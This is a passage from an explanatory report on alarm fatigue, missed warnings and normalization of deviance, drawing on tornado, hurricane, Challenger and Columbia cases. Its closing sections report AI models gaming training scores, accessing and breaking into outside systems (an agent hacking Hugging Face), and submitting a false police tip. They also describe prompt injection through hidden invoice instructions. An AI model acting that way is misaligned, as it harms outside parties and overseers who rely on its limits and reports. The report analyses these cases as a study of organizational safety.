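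Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, help to reconcile the two results. They interviewed people within a month of a severe storm and recorded sheltering separately from other protective action. Like Lim's respondents, these people badly underestimated how often warnings were false. Almost 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant never, although more than half the warnings were false in most areas. But people were less likely to act in counties where a larger share of warnings was actually false. In the study's model, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

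| Study | Measure of response | Result where more warnings were false |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues | What people said they did, within a month of the storm | Less action, and especially less sheltering |
| Lim and colleagues | What people remembered doing in a past tornado | No detectable difference |

The two surveys still contradict each other on whether people act at all. The margins of error in Lim's data allow a fall of about 6 per cent in the odds of acting, a third of what Trainor and colleagues found. Trainor's result probably deserves more weight because respondents' memories were fresher and it agrees with the casualty records, though he and his colleagues urge caution about it. If it is right, false alarms can change people's behaviour without changing their stated views of false alarms,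 and a questionnaire about trust would miss the effect. Questionnaires about alarm fatigue in nurses have the same weakness.

This doesn't mean forecasters should issue fewer warnings. Lim and colleagues advise them to warn when in doubt. In *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit. Forecasters had begun to do so by raising their threshold for warnings, but they missed more tornadoes as a result. But Simmons's study with Sutter found that fewer false alarms and longer notice had benefits of about the same size. Moving the threshold in either direction would therefore save few lives, if any.

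People may also fail to take shelter because none is available. On 22 January 2017, two tornadoes in Georgia killed 16 people on a day when the local weather office issued more than 25 tornado warnings. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors and found that they had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two mobile-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. Anyone who saw only the casualty figures and the number of warnings could easily have blamed complacency, though the people who died might have behaved differently from those who survived.

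### Hurricanes

Hurricanes approach over several days, so people have time to look for more information before deciding whether to leave. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter carried out less than two weeks after Fran. They asked people outside large shops in two coastal towns what they had done.

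The first false alarm, for Hurricane Bertha, does not seem to have put people off evacuating, since 42 per cent left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran. About three-quarters made the same choice both times. When the researchers asked about the next hurricane, 21 per cent said they would stay. Only a few of them gave false alarms as the reason, and more said they thought their homes were safe. Of those who planned to stay, 81 per cent had stayed for both storms.

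Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise in evacuations doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Perhaps 70 per cent would have evacuated for Fran if Bertha had never happened. One false alarm is also a weaker test of whether people stop heeding warnings than six months of sirens.

The false alarms may have done more damage to trust in officials. Residents named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source more than twice as often as the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2 per cent mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Like the students who could inspect containers in the chemical-plant experiments, these residents could check a warning before acting on it. People who hear an air-raid siren have only a few minutes to act and no forecast to check.

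### The terror alert that stayed on yellow

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour terrorist threat scale, from green (low) to red (severe). For at least the next five years, the national level never dropped below yellow ("elevated"), and it rose to orange ("high") eight times.

In *Color Bind*, Shapiro and Cohen (2007) explain why this did so little. The federal government could not order states, cities or companies to guard a bridge or search lorries, so it had to persuade them that an attack was likely enough to justify the cost of the precautions. An analyst makes a similar comparison when she decides whether an alarm is likely enough to be real to justify the effort of checking it. A warning changes the decision by raising the estimated chance of harm. A level that has been yellow since the first day cannot do that, because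 it gives people no reason to think that today is more dangerous than yesterday.

An orange alert at least signalled a change, but people still didn't know what to do. The orange alert of May 2003 came with a list of possible targets, including nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and financial institutions. One suggestion to businesses was to consider installing caller ID. The presidential directive that created the system did not explain what evidence would justify each colour. Its designers had expected agencies and local officials to work out their own measures for each level within a year, but the agencies had more pressing work and never did. By August 2004, 38 per cent of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

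Public indifference to the U.S. color-coded threat alerts is only partly alarm fatigue, because people never responded much to them in the first place. The permanent yellow level is closer to crisis normalization. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) argued that an alert is ineffective if it creates a vague dread and gives people nothing to do. He compared Americans' attitude to the alerts with Californians' attitude to earthquakes, which he described as short-term fear and long-term apathy.

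In 2009, a task force advising the Department of Homeland Security found that the public regarded the colour-coded terror alert system with indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. The task force proposed making blue, the second-lowest level, the normal state and lowering any raised level within 15 days. In 2011, the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its alerts describe a particular threat, recommend what people should do, and expire on a stated date unless officials extend them.

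Under the colour system, an official who lowered the level could expect blame if an attack followed, while leaving it at yellow was safe. When alerts expire on their own, officials must instead justify keeping one going, though they can still find a reason every time. In 2015, the department added bulletins, which describe general trends in terrorism, and it issued them almost continuously from January 2021 to November 2023.

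### Did people tire of pandemic rules?

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, British officials worried that if restrictions began too soon, people would tire of them. By the autumn of 2020, "pandemic fatigue" had become a common explanation for rising infections, and the World Health Organization's European office was using the term.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury (2021), in *Pandemic fatigue? How adherence to covid-19 regulations has been misrepresented and why it matters*, argued that the idea of pandemic fatigue misdescribed how people in Britain had behaved. Surveys found that the great majority were still following most of the rules, though many were finding life hard. People were much worse at isolating themselves when they had symptoms, but Reicher and Drury attributed this mainly to a lack of money and support. Someone who can't pay the rent without working will go to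 work even if she takes the virus seriously. They also pointed out that infections can rise because of what the rules allow, as when a government reopens pubs and encourages people back to offices.

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. It found that people kept their distance from others less as the year went on but wore masks more.

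The two papers are compatible, because most people can be following the rules even as the number doing so falls. The rise in mask-wearing is hard to explain if people had grown tired of warnings in general, since they should have given up masks too. The burden of each measure explains the pattern better. A mask is a minor nuisance, while keeping away from other people for nine months means losing company and sometimes income. Infections also fell in many countries during the northern summer, so some people may have relaxed because the danger was lower.

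Both papers rely largely on what people reported about themselves, and some will have hidden that they broke the rules. The papers' disagreement still matters for policy, because a government might send fewer or more varied warnings if people are tired of them, but would do better to offer sick pay if people can't afford to comply.

### Have people stopped listening to warnings about AI?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as an early case of crying wolf. AI companies, some of their employees, and researchers have issued many more warnings since.

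The charge combines two claims, that the warnings were false and that they make people ignore later ones. The first is hard to settle because most warnings about AI have no end date. A tornado warning covers a named area for a limited time, so people can check afterwards whether a tornado came. A warning that AI could one day cause a catastrophe can't be checked this way, so it can't be proven false or build up a record of success. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is easier to judge. It was probably wrong about the model, which seems to have caused little harm, but right about the kind of misuse, since machine-written spam and fake articles became common once stronger models arrived. Someone who remembers only that GPT-2 was supposedly too dangerous to release, and that nothing happened, has a reason to discount the next warning.

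Polls show that the public is still concerned about AI, which is not what one would expect if warnings had worn people out. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found this in all five surveys it compared. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

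These polls are good evidence that Americans have not dismissed the warnings. They don't show that the warnings caused the concern, which could also come from people's own experience of AI or from worries about jobs. They also don't show whether concern is rising or falling, because that would require asking similar samples the same question over several years.

Polls of concern are even weaker evidence about readiness to act, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned without doing anything about it. Ukrainians had good reason to fear missiles in September 2022, and they still moved less when the alarm sounded. The Americans whom Trainor's team interviewed thought false alarms were rare, yet they sheltered less where false alarms were common. Concern about AI could stay at 73 per cent while people gave less and less attention to each new warning.

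It is also unclear how someone would act on a warning about AI. People who hear a tornado siren can go to the basement, but there is no equivalent response to reading that AI may threaten human survival, so researchers can infer little from inaction about whether readers believed the warning. Narrower warnings would be easier to study. After police warn that criminals are cloning voices to demand money, researchers could count how many families agree on a password, and whether fewer do so after the fifth warning than after the first. For larger dangers, the people who most need to respond run hospitals, banks, power grids and AI companies, and researchers can't learn how they would react by polling the general public.

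## Does permanent emergency harm judgment and hide new dangers?

Constant emergency can harm an organization even if its staff answer every alarm. Managers may make worse decisions, and staff may be so busy with familiar dangers that they miss a new one. There is reasonable evidence that a sudden threat can make an organization more rigid, but very little about emergencies that last for years. There is strong evidence that people overlook things they aren't looking for, but weaker evidence that a large number of alarms causes this.

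### What a threat does to an organization

In 1981 the management researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis. They argued that individuals, groups and organizations respond to a threat to their vital interests in much the same way. People pay attention to less and consult fewer sources, and decisions move to fewer, more senior people. The organization then falls back on whatever it has practised most.

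Suppose a company's network is under attack. The head of security takes over every decision, stops listening to anyone outside the response team, and orders the measures that worked last time. This saves time if the attackers are also repeating what they did last time, but if they are doing something new, the head of security may learn of it after everyone else.

Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, notes that later writers often leave out half of it. Staw and his co-authors thought that rigidity could help when conditions change gradually and old habits still work. They also expected the opposite of rigidity, with more dissent and leaders losing control, in groups that blame themselves for the threat or don't expect to win. The threat-rigidity thesis is therefore hard to refute unless researchers first measure what people believe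 about the threat, because either tighter or looser control can fit it.

The 1981 paper by Staw et al. was also a review with no new data. The studies of individuals it covered were mostly stress experiments from the 1940s and 1950s.

Later tests have given mixed results. A 2001 study, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats affected organizations' actions as earlier research had predicted. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events rather than the researchers determine who faces the threat. They found that firms at risk of losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research and development.

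By contrast, Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action*, studied the entire carburettor industry over 20 years as a new technology threatened to replace its product. The firms responded with a burst of innovation, which Furr and Snow call a "last gasp".

Clark Gilbert's 2005 distinction between an organization's spending and its routines may reconcile these results. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert found that managers who saw a change as a threat were willing to move money, but their organizations stuck more rigidly to their usual ways of working. A carburettor firm could therefore spend heavily on better carburettors without learning to make anything else. If Gilbert is right, a large emergency budget is poor evidence that an organization is adapting.

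The research has a bigger gap on permanent emergencies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions. It called for studies that follow organizations over time. Without those, it is hard to say what happens in the third year of an emergency. Ukrainians moved less in response to each siren after a few months, and managers may likewise stop feeling threatened, in which case the threat-rigidity thesis no longer predicts that they will be rigid. However, the arrangements they made in the first week might survive, such as a rule that one executive must approve every change.

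### How urgent repairs crowd out prevention

Managers can also weaken an organization by dealing with whatever is most urgent, even when their judgment is sound. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call the result the capability trap. They drew on simulations and more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to chemicals.

Urgent work brings immediate results, while the benefits of prevention, such as maintenance and training, take longer to appear but last. If managers cut prevention to get through a bad month, output rises at first because machines and skills take time to deteriorate. Few people connect the eventual decline with the cut.

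For example, suppose a security team of five has 100 working days a month. Normally, it spends 60 on urgent repairs and 40 on prevention, which is just enough to keep repairs at 60. Each day of prevention the team skips adds half a day of repairs to every later month. In month 1, a wave of attacks adds 20 days of urgent work, and the team takes them from prevention. The last column shows what would have happened if the company had hired outsiders for those 20 days.

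| Month | Days of urgent work | Days left for prevention | Days of urgent work with outside help in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 (outsiders do 20) |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 60 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 60 |

In month 2 the team is still 10 days short on prevention, which adds another five days of repairs to month 3, but it appears to be recovering because the attacks are over and the workload has fallen. By month 4 it has more urgent work than it had during the attacks, although nothing new has happened. At this rate, repairs would take more than the team's 100 days by month 6.

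The outcome depends heavily on how quickly skipped prevention creates urgent work. If each skipped day of prevention added only a tenth of a day of repairs, month 4 would need about 62 days instead of 82.5. A team that started with 20 spare days would never fall into the trap.

Repenning and Sterman also explain why managers can stay in the trap for years. In one of their examples, managers pressure staff to do six more hours of productive work a week each. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see only the six hours, so they overestimate the extra effort by a factor of three and conclude that people had been slacking. When performance falls later, they apply more pressure. They also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects, since prevented problems are hard to notice.

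Repenning and Sterman saw the trap in almost every organization they studied, which is good evidence that it exists. Their findings are weaker evidence that a constant external threat causes it, because most of their examples came from factories and product development, where managers' own targets created the pressure. Security firms reported incidents and billable hours for October 2026, but those figures don't measure how much prevention their clients put off.

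### Crises that never become urgent

A slow danger is unlikely to get any of the 17.5 days left in month 4. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call such a danger a creeping crisis. It threatens something a society values or depends on, develops gradually, shows itself in small incidents, and gets too little attention from the authorities. Their examples include antibiotic resistance and organized crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned for years about the gangs' money and violence, but politicians did not make them a priority. In September 2019, an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, the lawyer for a witness against a gang leader, and the next day politicians said they were shocked.

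An organization can make a creeping crisis worse by handling incidents well. Boin and colleagues point out that attention may fade once officials have dealt with a symptom, and the underlying threat can then grow unnoticed. A security team that restores every hacked server within the hour may look so competent that nobody asks why the servers keep getting hacked.

Boin and colleagues draw on political scientists who argue that the public, the press and politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time and soon lose interest in each. A permanent emergency would presumably take up much of that attention. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it well. The 2020 paper offers a definition and a list of research questions, and Boin and colleagues describe their later book of case studies as a proof of concept.

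Another problem is that the definition counts a threat as a creeping crisis only if the authorities have done too little about it, so finding that creeping crises get too little attention proves nothing. A fairer test would start with a list of the slow threats that worried experts in 2010 and check whether organizations in constant emergency had dealt with fewer of them by 2020 than calmer organizations had.

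### Organizations that stay alert for years

Some organizations work under pressure for decades and have few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described these high-reliability organizations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), with aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants among their examples. Staff treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. These habits are almost the reverse of threat rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that they can make organizations less rigid in an emergency, as can crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and question their captain.

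Experience of dangerous work can also sharpen people's attention. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which a gun lay in plain view on the dashboard. About 58 per cent of police trainees missed it, compared with 33 per cent of experienced officers. Experience may not explain the whole gap, since officers who dislike the work or do it badly often leave.

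These organizations probably differ from an exhausted security team in their working conditions. The crew on a carrier's deck find out within seconds whether a landing went well, while an analyst who closes a real alert may never learn of her mistake. The crew have rehearsed deck fires many times, but nobody has rehearsed a new kind of attack. Carriers also have enough people for some to train while others work, and they eventually return to port, whereas the team of five in the example has no spare days.

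A carrier is also very busy most of the time without being in an emergency. Its record shows that people can stay alert through years of demanding routine, but it doesn't show whether they could do the same through years of crisis. Researchers picked these organizations for their good safety records. Others may have had the same habits and suffered a disaster anyway, so it is hard to know how much the habits contributed to safety.

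### Pearl Harbor and the noise around it

The classic account of people missing a new danger amid too much information is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. Before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and leaders in Washington knew that war was close. Wohlstetter argued that they had plenty of useful information, but that it was mixed with a mass of other information that suggested an attack elsewhere, such as in South-East Asia or on the Soviet Union. She called the useful information signals and the rest noise.

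The last hours before the attack fit her account well. More than an hour before the first bombs fell, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Officers had received false submarine reports before, so they waited for confirmation. Shortly after seven, two radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry.

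The historian David Kahn later disputed the wider argument. He pointed out that none of the messages the Americans had decoded mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor, so even a perfect analyst could not have found the plan in them. In his view, the United States had collected too little intelligence, and noise was not the main problem.

Expectations mattered too. The army's commander in Hawaii was worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. Boin and colleagues give a similar example from the Netherlands. The Dutch had stayed neutral in the First World War and did not expect Germany to invade in 1940, despite plenty of intelligence warning that it would.

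Kahn and Wohlstetter described two different reasons for missing a novel event. There may be no alarm for it, because nobody built one or nobody collected the information that would set it off. Or an alarm may go off but look like one that staff have learned to dismiss, as the radar operators' call did. Pearl Harbor probably involved both.

### An alarm every two seconds

The explosion at the Texaco oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is often cited as evidence that too many alarms hide the one that matters. A lightning storm disrupted the plant that morning. Over the following hours, staff kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid overflowed into pipes that led to the refinery's flare, one of them broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped and exploded. The official investigators found that the two operators on duty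 had received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read them, let alone decide what to do about them.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator that investigated, also reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. But it lists several other failures. The control system showed the outlet valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Maintenance had been inadequate, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

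This is strong evidence of overload but not of alarm fatigue, since real trouble at the plant set off most of the alarms. The valve is an example of the other reason for missing a danger. With only ten alarms that morning, the operators would have had a much better chance of working out what was wrong, but the screen would still have shown the valve as open.

### Why radiologists missed a gorilla

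People can miss something new and obvious even when they receive no alarms. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye-tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it.

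Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. It is different from missing rare targets in baggage searches, because those searchers knew what they were looking for. The radiologists found more nodules than people without medical training, but they were not looking for a gorilla.

Missing a gorilla in a lung scan matters little in practice, because real scans don't contain one. A more worrying experiment by Hults and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to search scans for nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Radiologists with more experience did no better. Unlike the police officers, who presumably knew to watch for a gun at a traffic stop, the radiologists were not expecting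 this kind of danger while searching for something else.

Another experiment tested more directly whether busy people miss more. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab near the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Of those who had to count the movements of the instruments, 8 per cent noticed the swab, compared with 47 per cent of those who only watched. About 90 per cent of both groups noticed the suture. This suggests that demanding work mostly makes people miss things at the edge of their attention, where a new danger is likely to appear.

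Hults and colleagues warn that many studies of this kind are small or have design flaws. The swab and the suture were in the same video, for example, so noticing one might have led people to look for the other. Counting movements for a few minutes is also very different from working through a year-long emergency. Still, many studies have found that people overlook the unexpected, so there is little doubt about the general effect.

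### What cutting alarms can and can't fix

The two reasons for missing a novel event need different remedies. Suppose the company in the earlier example faces ten new kinds of attack in one year. Six use methods that none of its detectors cover. The other four each set off an alarm that usually means somebody has mistyped a password. The company's five analysts can check only about 24 per cent of their alarms, so on average they will open about one of the four.

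If the company removes enough false alarms for the analysts to check all the rest, they will open all four alarms set off by real attacks, although they may still mistake some for mistyped passwords. They will miss the other six attacks, which set off no alarm. If the company instead cuts alarms by switching off the password rule, it will miss all ten attacks.

Fewer alarms could help with the six silent attacks by giving analysts time to search the network for activity that no alarm covers. This works only if managers leave them that time. Repenning and Sterman found that when companies became more efficient, many responded by cutting staff or raising targets. The company could instead add detectors that flag anything unusual, but Axelsson found that these tend to produce many more false alarms.

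Inattentional blindness is harder to fix with either method. Hults and colleagues found little evidence that people with better attention or memory notice more unexpected things, so an organization probably can't solve the problem by hiring sharper analysts. They suggest a second review by someone with a different task, who might look for things the first person did not.

### Why missed signals look obvious afterwards

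Most of what people believe about missed warnings comes from inquiries, which start with the disaster and work backwards, so the investigators already know which signal mattered. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them an ending, which was sometimes false. They rated that ending as more likely than other people did, even when it was false. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it.

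Hindsight also makes a missed warning look easier to catch than it was. Suppose an analyst closed the one alert that would have revealed a break-in, and it looked the same as 5,000 false alerts that year. An investigator sees a ten-minute check that the analyst failed to make. But to be sure of catching the break-in, the analyst would have had to check all the alerts, which would have taken about 833 hours, or 104 working days. The Milford Haven investigators avoided this mistake by counting every alarm in the last minutes before the explosion, so that readers could see how many the operators faced.

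The same bias affects the examples people choose. History books leave out the radar operator whose worrying blip turns out to be friendly bombers, and the team that picks the right alert out of thousands. Slow disasters are especially easy to misjudge. Experts had said for years that a pandemic was overdue, and Boin and colleagues note that when Covid-19 came, governments could look wilfully ignorant. Some probably had been, but a warning repeated every year has the same weakness as the terror alert that stayed on yellow.

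An inquiry could check its own judgment by mixing the crucial alert with a hundred others from the same week and giving them all to analysts who don't know what happened. If most of the analysts also close the crucial alert, the person who missed it was probably no more careless than they are. The test is easier than the real job, because people who know an inquiry has sent them a hundred alerts will suspect that one of them matters.

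## How do organizations come to accept warning signs, and are AI companies doing so?

The best-known study of an organization that accepted its own warning signs is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the source of the term "normalization of deviance." The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. To avoid hindsight bias, Vaughan read NASA's records in the order they were written, so she could see how each decision looked to someone who did not know what was coming.

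### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped the shuttle take off. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for damage to the rings, so any damage departed from the engineers' own standard.

Vaughan describes a sequence that repeated itself for five years. Engineers found a sign of danger and formally recorded it as a risk. They studied it and concluded that the joint would still work. Managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came home. When worse damage appeared, reviewers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original design. The presidential commission that investigated the accident published the measurements:

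| Flight | What engineers found | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | In a test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
| February 1984 | Erosion again, about 0.04 inches deep | A calculation put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas got past a primary ring and heated the backup | The backup was there for that purpose, and it held |
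| April 1985 | Gas ate 0.171 inches into a primary ring and damaged the backup | Engineers decided that the primary ring had never seated properly, and that a better leak check would catch this |

Each reason came from real engineering work. But the 1981 test showed only that a damaged ring could seal, not why gas was reaching the ring or how deep the next erosion would go. The 1984 calculation gave an upper limit, and the damage 14 months later was almost twice that deep. By then the team had a habit of finding a reason to tolerate each case, and it found one for this case too. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal hold on launches because of the seals, then waived it for each flight that followed.

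Repetition also made the warning signs easier to accept. Seven of the nine flights in 1985 came back with some ring damage. Vaughan argues that a warning sign seen on most flights becomes routine. She adds that these signs were mixed, because an undamaged flight often followed a damaged one.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting, because the forecast was close to freezing and cold rubber seals poorly. They proposed a new rule against launching with the rings below 53°F, their temperature on the January 1985 flight. NASA managers asked for the evidence. The engineers could show that gas had got past the rings at 53°F, but it had also done so on a flight at 75°F, so their data did not clearly show that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers talked privately, then overruled the engineers and approved the launch, although nobody had learned anything that evening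 to suggest the cold was less dangerous.

Vaughan found that people at NASA had followed the rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them to keep to a schedule. They reported the damage at NASA's formal pre-flight reviews and signed the waivers its procedures allowed. NASA was under pressure to launch because it had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights, but in her account the pressure worked mostly by shaping what everyone regarded as a reasonable standard of proof. An engineer's bad feeling and an ambiguous chart did not meet that standard. She also found that senior officials knew little about the seals, which she blamed on the organization passing information upward in ever shorter summaries.

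The presidential commission was harsher. It thought that managers at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and it noted that the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the engineers' objection. Vaughan answers that NASA's rules did not require anyone to tell them. If managers concealed the problem, an organization needs more honest managers, but if they followed the rules, replacing them all could lead to the same result.

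### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) has a chapter comparing the two disasters, and Vaughan advised the board.

NASA's specifications did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come loose on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which there were usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, staff came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study of the cause, let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch, and meanwhile cleared the next flights. While Columbia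 was in orbit, engineers who wanted pictures of the wing could not get them. The board found that managers asked engineers to prove the shuttle was in danger, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

After Challenger, NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint, and the boosters did not cause another disaster. But the accident did not reliably change how NASA handled the next part that showed problems.

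### A test for normalization

People now use Vaughan's term for almost any bad habit. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* applies it to oddities that staff at software companies take for granted, such as losing perhaps half of all new hires within a year. That may be foolish, but it breaches no standard the company had set for itself, and nothing suggests that anybody accepted it step by step. One tired person skipping a checklist is not normalization either. If the term covers all of these cases, using it no longer explains how a problem arose and only expresses disapproval.

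A stricter test of normalization looks at how an organization responds to an anomaly. The organization is normalizing the anomaly if it relaxes a limit without new evidence of safety, but not if it stops the work or changes the design.

Organizations can struggle to decide what counts as new evidence, because a run of good outcomes feels like evidence. Before the Challenger disaster, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. If every flight had carried a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns would still have been about 48 per cent (0.97^24). So the record was only weak evidence that the risk was lower than 3 per cent. It was even weaker evidence about Challenger's final launch, which took place on a colder morning than any before it.

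The test also needs a limit that somebody set beforehand. If an organization never decided how much damage was acceptable, it may be careless, but it has no standard to drift from. A pause, such as the hold NASA placed on launches in 1985, doesn't show that an organization kept to its limit, because the decision to restart can move the limit.

### Trusting AI because it worked last time

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI, in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Language models do not always follow their instructions, and they are least reliable under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Yet more and more products let a model's output trigger actions that matter. Rehberger argued that because this usually goes well, companies become less careful or drop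 human checks, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

The shuttle's record encouraged this reasoning. Willison had a related worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

The passages Willison quotes describe an industry, though, and the test applies only to a particular company and a particular limit. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve each payment its AI agent proposes. If it drops the rule after six months because no payment has gone wrong, that is normalization. If it first sends the agent 10,000 test payments, some with attacks hidden in the invoices, and drops the rule because the agent refused all the bad ones, it has new evidence, so by this test it has not normalized the risk. The test doesn't cover whether the person approving payments was checking them carefully. Many firms probably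 never had the rule and gave the agent access to the bank account from the first day. Rehberger's essay is a good reason to look for normalization, but finding it would require the firms' own records.

### Anomalies that stopped the work

An AI agent that OpenAI was testing made headlines in July 2026 for hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, though the headlines were not about prompt injection. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

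After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own tests and found similar cases. It has published more detail than OpenAI about what it did next. Its post from the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers the first three rows of the table below. The "training environments" are practice tasks with automatic scoring, on which a model learns by trial and error.

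| 2026 | What went wrong | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| February | A model in training was learning to game its scores | Threw away three days of training and changed the environments |
| April | Flawed training environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | Froze all changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent, and put those back only once fixed |
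| July and August | Models in security tests had gained access to real outside systems | Paused the outside tests, some internal ones and the riskier training, and restarted most of it with better isolation and monitoring |
| October | Models had taken unintended actions on real websites | Turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations |

None of these four responses is normalization. Each time, work stopped or the company undid it, and the company changed part of its process. The February and April decisions came before the incidents that made the news, so a wish to look responsible after bad publicity doesn't explain them. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability, and paused most new features. A company that had come to see these problems as ordinary would probably not have done that.

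The evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic wrote the account and chose what to include. The test also covers only what people do once they know about an anomaly, and in several cases Anthropic found out late. It discovered in August that an early version of one model had broken into outside systems in January.

The October case is an example of late discovery. On 18 July, a small Claude model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip from a witness who did not exist. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They found that the website had marked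 it as spam and that no investigator had received it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

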